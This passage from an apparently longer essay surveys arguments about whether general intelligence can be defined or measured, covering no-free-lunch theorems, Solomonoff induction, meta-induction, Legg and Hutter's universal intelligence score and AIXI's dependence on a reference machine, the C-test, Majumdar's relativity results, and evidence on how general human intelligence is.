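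For example, a mixture might give weight ½ to the predictor "always 1", ¼ to "1 and 0 in turn", and ¼ to "fair coin". The data 1, 1, 1 rule out the alternating predictor. The mixture's probability for 111 is therefore ½ + ¼ × ⅛, or about 0.531, and its probability for 1111 is ½ + ¼ × 1/16, or about 0.516. Dividing the second by the first gives a probability of 97% that the next symbol is 1.

The method comes with a guarantee for any sequence of data. Suppose a predictor that gives probability p to what actually happens loses log₂(1/p) points, or bits, so that a probability of ½ costs one bit and a probability of ¼ costs two. Then:

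total loss of the mixture − total loss of predictor i ≤ log₂(1/wᵢ)

This is because ξ(x) includes the term wᵢνᵢ(x), so it can never be smaller than that term. If a predictor has a program of 20 binary digits, its weight is 2⁻²⁰, and the mixture loses at most 20 bits more than the predictor does, even over a billion predictions. A single method can therefore compete with every program in every environment. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems because all the programs do badly on patternless data, so the mixture can match them and still do badly.

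The main difficulty is that no computer can run Solomonoff's predictor. Sterkenburg explains why with an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, a program can generate a sequence by always choosing a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. Another program can therefore predict this sequence perfectly, but the original predictor never learns it. So no runnable predictor can learn every sequence that a program can produce. Engineers could run a version of Solomonoff's predictor with a time limit, but it would lose the general guarantee. Sterkenburg adds that any practical method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor on some reference machine, so the advice to approximate it gives engineers almost no guidance.

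Sterkenburg also doubts that the guarantee supports a preference for simplicity. The guarantee requires only that every predictor has some positive weight, so a mixture that favoured certain long programs would have the same kind of guarantee with different constants. The weights have to shrink eventually, because infinitely many of them add up to at most one, but this does not determine which programs should get the most weight.

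### Competing with every accessible method

Schurz tries to show only that one method will do about as well as the best method we have access to, not that induction will succeed. He calls it meta-induction because it applies induction to the methods themselves, relying more on those with better records.

Copying the method with the best record so far can fail. Suppose method A is right only on even days and method B only on odd days, and the copier follows A whenever they are tied. On day 1 it follows A, which is wrong. B now leads, so on day 2 it follows B, which is also wrong. The methods are then tied again and the pattern repeats, so the copier is never right, even though A and B are each right half the time. Schurz's preferred version averages the methods' predictions, with weights that depend on their records. In the long run it does at least as well as the best accessible method, whatever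 the sequence of events, though it may lag slightly behind in the short run.

Schurz reconciles this with the theorems in two ways. Over endless sequences, the equal weights give a total probability of zero to the worlds where meta-induction does better than inferior methods, even though there are infinitely many such worlds. Over short sequences, methods can have the same average score but different spreads, and meta-induction does very well in regular environments while avoiding heavy losses in irregular ones.

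Wolpert accepts the mathematics but not the conclusion. He argues that the mathematics concerns head-to-head comparisons between methods, and that standard Bayesian decision theory gives no reason to choose a method on that basis. He adds that scientists consider only a few theories at a time and don't revise them after every observation, so the guarantee is weak for actual science. He offers a counterexample in which cross-validation and anti-cross-validation choose between a method that always predicts the more common label and one that always predicts the rarer label. Cross-validation and anti-cross-validation always give opposite answers here, so under any distribution in which anti-cross-validation beats chance, cross-validation does worse than chance.

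Schurz agrees that such distributions exist, but replies that his guarantee covers only accessible methods. If meta-induction has access to the predictions of anti-cross-validation, it will come to rely on them once they prove better. This is a good answer to the counterexample, but it also limits what the guarantee can show, because meta-induction will not work if none of the accessible methods does. The guarantee gives us a reason to follow methods that have done well, but no reason to expect that any will continue to do so.

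### Guarantees relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald question the way the theorems describe learning algorithms. Wolpert treats an algorithm as a procedure that needs only data, but many standard methods also need a model, the set of hypotheses the user is willing to consider. Suppose someone wants to predict from temperature, colour and smell whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty, and assumes that only one of these matters. If each has two values, there are six possible rules, including "hot bowls are tasty" and "cold bowls are tasty". A standard method picks the rule with the fewest errors on past bowls. With enough bowls from the same source, it will almost certainly pick a rule that is nearly as accurate as the best of the six. A method that picks the rule with the most errors has no such guarantee.

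The guarantee is relative to the six rules, and all six may be poor. It also holds for very large sets of rules. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if one used 20,000 held-out examples to choose among 100 million models, the chosen model's error rate on new data would, with more than 99% probability, be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on those examples. But all 100 million models could still be inaccurate. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) similarly argues that a method can be justified relative to a model even though no model has an absolute justification.

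Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this matches how people reason. They draw on the philosophers Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha, who argue that every inductive inference needs some assumption but that no single assumption has to support all of them. A weather forecaster relies on facts about the atmosphere and a doctor on facts about the body, and neither needs a principle about the whole universe. Each of these assumptions still needs support from earlier inductions, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not claim to have ended that regress.

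Their account fits a statistician choosing a model for one study better than it fits a general-purpose AI system. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that as people apply machine learning to more kinds of problems, the necessary assumptions become harder to defend in advance. Sterkenburg maintains that the lesson is the same for deep neural networks: researchers should find out what biases the networks have and which kinds of data those biases suit.

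### The information vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that low complexity helps to explain why neural networks succeed, but they respond to Goldblum and colleagues' argument by asking "low complexity relative to what, and why". Their answer replaces simplicity with accessibility. An information vantage point is all the information that an observer can already consult. For an AI program with a command line, this includes the files on its computer, the installed software and whatever it can reach on the internet. Information is accessible if a short instruction retrieves it. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but a short download command will fetch it, and the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough for someone who knows where to find a copy. A library of all possible books would not make any book more accessible, because the directions to a particular book would be as long as the book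 itself.

They then give Solomonoff's predictor access to the vantage point, so that every program in the mixture can consult it. Their Theorem 3 compares this universal predictor with any rival. In simplified notation:

L(M, x) − L(R, x) ≤ I(R : x | q) + c

Here x is the data, q is the vantage point, M is the universal predictor with access to q, and R is the rival. L is the total loss in bits, and c is a constant that depends only on the reference machine. I(R : x | q) is the information about the data that is in the rival's code but not in the vantage point. It equals how many bits lower M's loss would be if M also had access to the rival's code.

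If M had access to the rival's code, one of its programs could run the rival, so M's loss would be at most c bits above the rival's. Without the code, M's loss is higher by I(R : x | q), by definition. M's loss therefore exceeds the rival's by at most c + I(R : x | q) bits.

Suppose the data are the results of 1,000 fair coin tosses to be made next year. A rival whose code happens to list all the results loses nothing, while M loses about 1,000 bits. The rival's advantage comes entirely from information that nobody could have had when its code was written. A rival whose code lists only 30 of the results could beat M by about 30 bits. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that a short program can't be expected to create much of this information, even if it makes random choices, because the amount it produces on average is at most about the program's length.

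Like Schurz's result, Theorem 3 does not guarantee accurate predictions. M would do badly in a world without patterns, but a rival could do much better only if its code already contained part of the answer. Theorem 3 is stronger than Schurz's result in one respect, because the rivals include every possible program, not only a collected list of methods.

However, no computer can run M, for the reason Putnam gave. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that any predictor a computer can run can fall behind another without limit, even when the other needs about the same computing time. Theorem 3 therefore describes an ideal that an actual system may fall far short of.

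It also ignores time, which matters a great deal in practice. *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant*, an online discussion about general AI, gives the example of a chess program with a table of good opening moves. With equal computing time, this program can beat a general game-playing program, although the general program could work out the same moves if it had longer. Since the moves follow from the rules, the table contains almost no information in the sense of Theorem 3. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that with infinite computation perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer. For real systems, much of the difference between a good learner and a poor one is how much time and computation they need to make discoveries. A specialised program may have a lasting advantage because someone has already done that work.

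Finally, the standard depends on the observer, because a universal predictor is the best possible only relative to what that observer already has. A forecaster with satellite data has a different vantage point, and so a different universal predictor, from one without. A rival that contains the satellite data could do much better than the universal predictor of the forecaster who lacks them, but the data would give it no advantage over the universal predictor of the forecaster who has them. Ebtekar and colleagues include any useful machine in the vantage point, so they don't have to choose one reference machine for everybody.

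## Measuring intelligence over all computable environments

Solomonoff's method favors short programs, but it only predicts what comes next. Legg and Hutter apply the same preference to agents that act, and their intelligence score is the main technical support for the universal-measure thesis.

### The formula

*Universal Intelligence* gives an agent π this score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Each environment has weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity on the reference machine, so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.

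The environment provides the rewards, so it also sets the goal. Chess with a reward for winning and chess with a reward for losing are two different environments.

Comparing agents by total reward requires deciding how patient they should be. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step, while another explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per step. The first leads by about 90 to 36 after 100 steps, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. To avoid adding a patience parameter, Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so each environment has its own balance between early and late rewards.

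An environment's weight depends on its complexity, not its difficulty. A complex environment can be easy, for example if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter accept this because they want the score to favour agents that prefer simple explanations, even when the preference leads to disaster. In their example, someone lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player keeps the note after every "yes" and loses it after every "no", except that a "yes" in round 13 gets the player shot. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no" and survive, but Legg and Hutter still call "yes" the more intelligent answer, given what the player knew.

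Under this formula, the chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which has a small weight. A program that merely records which actions have led to reward scores higher, because it can exploit simple regularities in many environments.

AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter defined in 2000, gets the highest possible score. At each step, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far and gives more weight to the simpler ones. It then takes the action that leads to the highest expected total reward across those environments. No computer can run AIXI, partly because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Still, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) places artificial general intelligence and superintelligence on a continuum based on Legg and Hutter's score, with AIXI at the end.

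### Why the no-free-lunch theorems do not apply

The original theorems require equal weights, which Legg and Hutter don't use. Search algorithms also perform equally well on average under some unequal weights, but only if shuffled versions of a problem have the same probability. Shuffling usually changes the length of the shortest description, and therefore the weight Legg and Hutter assign. For example, an environment that rewards an agent for alternating between "up" and "down" has a very short description. An environment that rewards one particular patternless list of 1,000 ups and downs needs about 1,000 binary digits to describe, so its weight is tiny. An agent that learns to alternate gains far more from the first environment than it could lose in any one environment like the second.

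Choosing weights avoids the theorems, but it doesn't show that the choice is correct. Legg and Hutter justify their choice by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Someone who accepts the principle still has to decide which descriptions count as simple.

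### How the reference machine changes the ranking

Suppose there are only three environments, and two reference machines describe them with programs of different lengths:

| Environment | Length and weight on machine 1 | Length and weight on machine 2 | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 digits, 1/4 | 9 digits, 1/512 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 5 digits, 1/32 | 5 digits, 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
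| 3 | 9 digits, 1/512 | 2 digits, 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Score on machine 1 | | | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Score on machine 2 | | | 0.06 | 0.25 |

On machine 1, A's score is 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/32 + 0.2 × 1/512, or about 0.23, and most of it comes from environment 1. Machine 2 gives that environment very little weight, so B leads by about 0.25 to 0.06 even though neither agent has changed.

Each description here changes by at most seven digits, but a seven-digit change multiplies or divides a weight by 128. Hernández-Orallo (2014) points out in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* that a constant difference in length matters little for long descriptions, but the shortest descriptions carry most of the weight. He calls the formula a "metadefinition" because a suitable machine can turn it into virtually any measure of performance. Legg and Hutter acknowledge in *Universal Intelligence* that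 changing the machine can change the ranking of agents, but they expect the effect to be minor when both machines are simple and the agents are highly intelligent.

### How far the score can change

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that the effect can be as large as the scale allows. (Hutter also helped devise the measure.) They scale rewards so that scores lie between 0 and 1, then add an environment they designed and give it nearly all the weight. Every other computable environment keeps a little weight, so the new weighting is still universal in the technical sense.

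Suppose AIXI's first action would be "left". The added environment gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent's first action is "left", and 1 forever otherwise. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores less than 0.001, and any agent that starts with "right" scores more than 0.999. AIXI is the best agent only when the score weights environments the same way AIXI does.

One can also keep the score fixed and change AIXI's own weights so that it performs badly. This works for any policy that a program can carry out, such as doing nothing. Leike and Hutter add an environment that looks normal while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. They call the result a dogmatic prior. In one version, AIXI assigns the punishing environment a probability of about 99%. It therefore expects a reward of at most about 0.01 from any departure,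 and follows the policy as long as it expects more from doing so. While it follows the policy, its experience fits the normal and punishing environments equally well, so the 99% never falls. If the policy gets only every third digit of a binary sequence right, so does AIXI, which is worse than guessing at random.

So for any universal weighting, some version of AIXI scores almost as badly as possible. For any policy a program can carry out, including doing nothing, some weighting gives it almost the highest possible score.

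Agent C in the first section beat A and B on every task, so ranking it above them took no weights. Over all computable environments, weights are always needed because, as Leike and Hutter prove, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. Where two agents first choose differently, each choice has some environment that rewards it for ever and punishes the other. *Universal Intelligence* ranks an agent that remembers the last two steps above one that remembers only the last step, because it can exploit every regularity that the other can. This ranking is plausible, but in some environments the agent with the longer memory does far worse, and on some reference machines those environments have most of the weight.

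### Why a constant is harmless in prediction but not in action

Solomonoff's predictor has an invariance theorem, which guarantees that changing the reference machine changes the results by no more than a constant. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that when a program can generate the sequence being predicted, a new machine changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant, which hardly matters over a long sequence. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in algorithmic information theory usually treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant, and prove theorems that hold for every machine.

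AIXI has no such theorem. A predictor sees the next symbol whether or not it guessed correctly, so its mistakes give it evidence against the beliefs that caused them. An agent's actions, however, affect what it sees and which rewards it can still get. An agent might face two doors, one leading to a reward of 1 for ever and the other to a reward of 0 for ever. A difference of 20 binary digits between two machines can change the odds the agent gives to each possibility by a factor of about a million, and so decide which door it opens. If it opens the wrong one, it can never make up the loss. It can also miss the reward for ever by wrongly believing that the good door is dangerous, because it will never open that door and find out.

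The difference disappears if the agent maximizes only its next reward. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI then succeeds at predicting sequences, because later punishments don't affect its choices.

### Natural machines and forgiving environments

Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, and defenders of the measure can object that a natural machine would give sensible scores. But Leike and Hutter report that nobody has found a principle that picks out the natural machines. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily other machines can simulate them. His method is like moving at random from machine to machine, favouring machines that the current one can simulate with a short program, and asking where one spends the most time. But the probabilities of being at each machine never settle into a stable distribution.

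Another proposal is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but someone then has to choose the standard. The rule may also fail to exclude dogmatic priors. In the 99% case, the rigged machine can run the original one with fewer than ten extra digits. The translator in the other direction has to describe the original machine and the favoured policy, but a policy like "do nothing" has a very short description. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes Sunehag and Hutter's attempt to construct better machines, on which useful programs are short, but they also had to start with an initial machine.

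The information vantage point of Ebtekar and colleagues removes the need to choose one machine for everyone, but a score based on it could rank the same two agents differently for different observers.

Legg and Veness (2011) suggest in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that AIXI would score highly on any machine if it could first practise on environments drawn from the test. Practice could teach AIXI that "left" is fatal if someone restarted it after each failure. But AIXI would then score highly because it had learned the test's weighting, so its score would not show that any one weighting is correct.

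The other main reply is to leave out environments in which a mistake can be permanent. Leike and Hutter confirm that this helps in one class of environments, where the agent can always return to any situation. There, an agent that weights environments as AIXI does eventually performs as well as possible, provided it looks further and further ahead. But this guarantee covers only the long run, and early rewards also count towards the score. The reference machine still sets the weights of the remaining environments, so the ranking of agents like A and B can reverse. This class also leaves out important situations, since people can make permanent mistakes, including fatal ones.

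Giving AIXI an extra drive to explore doesn't solve the problem either. Leike and Hutter describe such an agent, whose average performance approaches the best still available to it, whichever machine is used. To do this, it must take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, because the best reward still available there is very low.

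These replies can produce a useful measure once someone has chosen a machine or a class of environments, but they don't show that any one choice is correct for every agent and purpose, as the universal-measure thesis requires. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

### Letter series and the C-test

Researchers also tried to turn this mathematics into tests they could run. The earliest was the C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published in 1998, nine years before *Universal Intelligence*. Test-takers give the next letter in a series. For example, after a, d, g, j comes m, and after a, a, z, c, y, e, x comes g, because two series alternate. The test measures complexity as the length of a program that generates the series plus the logarithm of its running time, a sum that a computer can calculate. The first example has a complexity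 of 9 and the second 12. The test uses only series with one clearly simplest continuation, so the choice of reference machine matters less.

People did worse on the C-test's more complex letter series, and their results correlated with their IQ scores. But in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that averaged about 96 on twelve IQ tests, close to the human average. They had designed it for types of question they had already seen, and said it was not intelligent. *AI Evaluation* (2014) reports that this result was a major setback for the C-test as a general test for machines. A program can be good at letter series and nothing else, even though success at them may indicate broad ability in people.

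Legg and Veness object that the C-test doesn't test exploration, because the test taker only watches a series and never affects what comes next. Constructing the test also took a lot of computation. By their account, finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program meant running more than two trillion programs.

### Universal psychometrics

Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a more ambitious test in 2010, meant to work for people, animals, machines and groups, including systems that do not exist yet. The tester could change how a subject receives the task, but not the task itself. The test would adapt to the subject's ability and speed, and would give a more accurate score the longer it ran. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call this broader project universal psychometrics.

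A prototype test put people and programs in small artificial worlds of three, six or nine randomly connected locations. People did no better than Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) concludes that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly". Legg and Veness suspect that the test's random patterns suited algorithms better than people.

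This conclusion relies on a prior judgement that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. *Universal Intelligence* left open whether people would outscore some learning algorithms, because human brains are specialised for information from human senses. If a surprising result counts against the test, human judgement is the real standard, but if it doesn't, it is hard to see how any result could show that the test is wrong.

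### Random programs as environments

Legg and Veness tested agents in environments generated by random programs. They used a programming language with eight symbols and added an instruction for producing random output. Short programs come up more often in random sampling, so a plain average over the sample already gives them more weight. They discarded programs that used more than 1,000 computing steps in a turn. They also ran each program with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

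The researchers compared five learning agents and ran most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 turns per environment, the agents ranked in the order they expected, from one that only tracks the average reward of each action up to MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. MC-AIXI learned slowly and did not rank first in shorter runs. Small changes to the machine, such as using 2, 10 or 20 symbols on its tape instead of 5, had little effect on the results.

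This is evidence that a simple machine can produce sensible rankings, but it comes from one machine and a handful of related agents. Legg and Veness acknowledge the need to try other machines, since the choice affects how much each environment counts. A machine based on Lisp, a language built around lists, would give more weight to environments with list-like structure, while one based on the logic language Prolog would favour those with logical rules.

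Several practical problems help explain why such tests never became standard benchmarks. *AI Evaluation* notes that most random environments don't separate good agents from bad ones, because every agent gets the same score or soon becomes stuck. Very small environments also get too much weight, and the original measure ignores speed. Legg and Hutter weight each environment by the complexity of the environment itself. Hernández-Orallo disagrees, and would instead measure difficulty by the complexity of the simplest acceptable solution and give harder problems at least as much weight as easy ones. Interest in this kind of test has continued, and *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) presents a new C-test that uses language models as its reference.

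### Majumdar's relativity results

Legg and Hutter deliberately leave computing resources out of their definition. They argue that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) instead argues that the claim "this agent has general intelligence" is undefined until one specifies the tasks, their weighting, the score and the resources the agent may use.

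Majumdar then lists nine conditions that an agent must meet relative to those four choices. Breadth, for example, might require a score of at least 0.7 on tasks that make up 90% of the weight. Other conditions require the agent to learn new tasks quickly, combine skills, cope with small changes and judge its own chances of success.

Majumdar's central theorem is that an agent can have general intelligence under one weighting and lack it under another. The proof puts all the weight on a task the agent does well, then all the weight on a task it does badly. The theorem follows from the definition alone, so someone who rejects a definition based on weights, as supporters of the universal-measure thesis may, has no reason to accept the conclusion.

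Another theorem states that the lowest average an agent can get under any weighting of a finite list of tasks is its score on its worst task. This also follows directly from the definition of an average. A claim of general intelligence can therefore be independent of the weighting, although Majumdar concludes that none can. For example, an agent that scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on three tasks averages at least 0.7 under every weighting. Majumdar accepts that such worst-case standards are well defined, but objects that a single very hard task can ruin an agent's result. That is a good practical reason to avoid these standards, but a claim based on one is still meaningful, though it has to name the tasks, the score and the resources.

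Majumdar also argues that an agent that fails any task can lose its general intelligence through an arbitrarily small shift in the weighting. This does not follow if the agent fails less than the breadth condition allows. Suppose the condition allows failure on 10% of the weight and the agent currently fails on 2%. More than eight percentage points of weight must move to tasks it fails before it breaks the condition. An arbitrarily small shift is enough only if the agent is already at the limit. Majumdar's theorem as stated covers only shifts larger than the permitted failure rate, so it doesn't support the claim about arbitrarily small shifts.

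The theorem on robustness contains an error. According to the theorem, an agent fails the robustness condition if some change to the tasks makes it do noticeably worse on any share of them, however small. But the condition permits some failures, so an agent that does noticeably worse on 1% of tasks still passes if the condition allows 5%. The proof works only if the permitted rate is zero.

Majumdar's result on transfer relies on an established theorem from learning theory. It bounds the expected gap between an agent's average score on the tasks it trained on and its average score on new tasks from the same distribution. This helps judge evidence of transfer, but it doesn't limit how widely an agent can apply what it has learned.

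Finally, Majumdar argues that no program can decide, for every agent, whether it has general intelligence. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs compute. But Majumdar's agents have fixed limits on time and memory, and Rice's theorem does not automatically apply to programs with such limits. If the list of tasks is finite and every run has a time limit, a tester could in principle find the answer by checking every case. Even where no method works for every agent, someone might prove that a particular agent meets the conditions.

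## Whether human intelligence is general

People are the usual example of general intelligence. If people are specialists too, that is the best evidence for the no-generality thesis, and "human-level general intelligence" is a confusing name for a goal. Chollet argues that people are specialists, as do Goldfeder and colleagues, and they rely on similar facts.

### The case that people are specialists

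Put together, their arguments run roughly as follows:

1. Evolution shaped the human mind for a limited set of problems, mostly to do with survival in the physical world.
2. People do well at tasks that resemble those problems and much worse at other tasks, even when the other tasks are no harder for a computer.
3. At some of these unfamiliar tasks, even the best-trained people lose to programs that are easy to write.
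4. People overlook their limits because they judge generality by the tasks that people can do.
5. The tasks that people can learn are a tiny part of all possible tasks.
6. Human intelligence is therefore not general.

Chollet accepts most of this argument but not its conclusion, because he thinks human intelligence is general in a limited sense. The claim that humans lose to easily written programs comes mainly from Goldfeder and colleagues, who use chess as their example.

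Chollet's comparison with physical fitness (see the first section) helps explain how people could overlook the limits of their intelligence. A statistician could extract a general factor of fitness from people's scores at different sports, as psychologists do with intelligence tests. This factor wouldn't measure how well people function in environments that no fitness test includes. Intelligence tests also contain only tasks that people can understand and perform, so high correlations between test scores can't show that human intelligence extends beyond tasks of that kind.

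### Shortest and longest routes

Some of the best evidence that people are better at particular kinds of task comes from the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of points. Ten points can be joined in 181,440 round trips, yet people can draw good ones by eye. *Optimizing and "Pessimizing"* (Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod, 2006) reports that untrained adults reliably beat simple algorithms on problems with up to 60 points.

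They also asked people for the longest round trip. A computer that checks every trip does the same work to find the longest trip as to find the shortest, because the list of trips is the same. But people were significantly worse at finding long trips than short ones, and did worse than the very simple rule of going from each point to the farthest one not yet visited.

One difference between the tasks is that a shortest trip on a flat surface never needs to cross itself, so a good answer tends to look like a tidy outline. For four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, the shortest trip follows the outline and has length 4. The other two trips use both diagonals, cross over themselves and have length 4.83. People also seem to use visual grouping. In UC Irvine's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Human Cognition for Solving the Travelling Salesperson Problem* (2025), participants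 sorted points into clusters and also drew short routes through them. On 52% of trials, the route followed the participant's own clusters exactly. Grouping nearby points is much less useful for finding a longest trip, which has to keep moving between distant points. However, *The Traveling Eyeball Problem* (Cherian, Haefner and Biro, 2026) describes the mechanisms behind human performance as poorly understood.

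Chronicle and colleagues reason that general spatial intelligence would make people equally good at finding short and long routes, so the gap suggests a specific, inherent ability to find short ones. But adults have looked for short routes all their lives and have hardly ever needed long ones, so a general learner with the same experience could show the same gap. Anyone with a ruler could also follow the farthest-point rule after one sentence of instruction, and would then do as well as the algorithm that beat the participants. The experiments are good evidence of a bias in what people do without training, but they don't show how much people could learn.

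### From two dimensions to four

Chollet also points out that people are excellent at finding their way and packing shapes in two dimensions, noticeably worse in three, and "effectively unable" to handle four. He suggests this is because people use brain mechanisms that evolved for navigating in two dimensions.

People may be able to learn some four-dimensional tasks. *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces* (Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh, 2020) reviews several experiments on this. In one, five adults practised for several weeks in a four-dimensional computer maze, where colours from red to blue showed their position along the fourth dimension. At the end of a maze they had to point back to the start, and they did this better than two computer models that used only three-dimensional reasoning. In another experiment, twelve people had up to three hours to explore a hypercube, the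 four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Eight could then find their way to at least 70% of the checkpoints in a four-dimensional space.

*Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces* (He, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people in a virtual-reality headset could tell which of two moving objects was rigid. One object kept its shape as it turned, the other changed shape, and participants had three seconds to choose. When they could move their heads, they were right about 97% of the time for cubes and 91% for hypercubes (four-dimensional cubes). The difference was not statistically significant, but only five people took part, so the test could easily have missed a real one. When the viewpoint was fixed, accuracy for hypercubes fell to 53% in one condition, close to guessing. The paper calls the ability "3 1/2 D perception" because there was no evidence that anyone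 fully experienced a fourth dimension.

Ogmen and colleagues warn that participants in such studies may be using shortcuts. Someone could solve the maze task with algebra, for example, without picturing four-dimensional space. This matters much more for theories of perception than for the question of which tasks people can do, because a shortcut that works is still a way of doing the task. A person who cannot picture a hypercube with sides of length 1 can still calculate that its longest diagonal is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. The studies are too small to show what people in general could learn, but they suggest that people who start poorly on an unfamiliar task can sometimes improve.

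### Chess

LeCun's example in the December 2025 podcast was chess. He said "we suck" at it because people lack the memory to search through the tree of possible moves (quoted in The Decoder). If each position allows about 30 moves, looking six moves ahead means considering 729 million sequences, which would take 23 years at one per second.

Goldfeder and colleagues develop the argument with Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player in history. They treat him as the limit of what human adaptation can achieve at chess, but say it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays far better. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards.

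Hassabis replied on X that it was "amazing that humans could have invented chess in the first place", and that it is remarkable what brains that evolved for hunting and gathering can do. He said nobody should expect perfect play from Carlsen, who has finite memory and limited time for each move.

The chess argument shows that human learning can stop well short of the best possible performance, but not that human intelligence is narrow. In the first section, agent A scored 90 and 20 on two tasks, while agent B scored 60 on both. A's higher score on the first task doesn't make B narrower. If generality required being the best at everything, neither people nor any other system that loses to a specialist at something would be general.

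A claim about generality has to say how well the agent must perform, as well as which tasks count. Almost anyone can move chess pieces at random, but that isn't enough to put chess within their scope. Chess is within Carlsen's scope if the standard is competent play, but not if it is matching the best programs.

Chollet draws nearly the opposite lesson from human chess. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. A chess program may have no such ability, because its programmers worked out how it should play. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves want to judge intelligence by how fast a system learns new tasks. By that measure, Carlsen's playing strength matters less than how much practice he needed to reach it.

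### Learning anything computable

Hassabis's main argument was that brains could learn anything computable if they had enough time, memory and data. His reason was that brains and AI foundation models are both "approximate Turing Machines". A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and a suitable one can run any program. Elon Musk publicly agreed with him.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that it is far from obvious that the brain is approximately such a machine. Even if it were, they argue, it would make little difference, because people have finite time, memory and attention and can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

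The argument from Turing machines shows little about finite learners. An old home computer is an approximate Turing machine too, and nobody would call it generally intelligent for that reason. Running a program is also different from learning one. With enough paper and patience, a person could carry out any program someone else had written down, but to learn from experience they would have to find the program themselves. If the brain is a Turing machine, Putnam's argument about runnable predictors applies to it too, so there are computable patterns it could never learn by observation alone, however much time and memory it had.

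But the reply about a tiny sliver implies that people, pocket calculators and every computer anyone could ever build are all extremely narrow. Suppose a task is to answer yes or no in situations that differ in 60 yes/no features. There are 2⁶⁰ situations, or about 10¹⁸, and so about 2 to the power of 10¹⁸ possible rules for answering. A memory of 10¹⁵ bits can represent at most 2 to the power of 10¹⁵ of them. That share is vanishingly small, and would remain so with a hundred times as much memory. Nearly all of these rules are also patternless, so nobody is worse off for failing to learn them.

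In an interview with the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Hassabis says that most things in nature, from the behaviour of a cell to the orbit of a planet, have a stable structure. If the tasks people care about share enough structure, a finite learner can handle many of them while ignoring almost all possible rules. How much structure these tasks share, and how much of it human brains can learn, are empirical questions.

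### Tasks that evolution never posed

Goldfeder and colleagues write that people adapt extremely well "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". They cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is easy for people and hard for computers, while chess is the reverse. Evolutionary psychologists attribute such contrasts to the brain's many inherited abilities. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, Tooby (2023) describes the brain as a set of evolved programs, full of "immensely powerful tricks, hacks, and heuristics".

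An ability can be useful for things it didn't evolve to do. People can play the piano and solve linear algebra problems, although their ancestors didn't need either skill to survive. Chollet finds this remarkable, and he thinks it is possible because evolution favours adaptability in minds as it does in bodies. He also argues that inborn assumptions about objects, numbers and space make human learning so efficient. If so, specialised machinery in the brain may make broad learning possible, and evidence of that machinery is not evidence against broad learning.

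Chess and the piano, two of the usual examples of human breadth, are weaker evidence than they seem, because people invented them and presumably kept the versions that suited human minds and hands. A chessboard, for example, is flat and has only 64 squares. Judging human generality by intelligence tests has the same flaw. Science is better evidence, because nobody designed atoms to be easy for people to understand, yet physicists learned to predict their behaviour. Even in science, we can count only the patterns people have found, not those they have missed.

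### Writing, tools and institutions

Chollet gives multiplying ten-digit numbers as an example of a problem that needs more working memory than people have. Most adults can do it on paper, with 100 single-digit multiplications and some addition. Chollet acknowledges in a footnote that external resources and cooperation make people more general, but says the gain is incremental and still falls short of universality.

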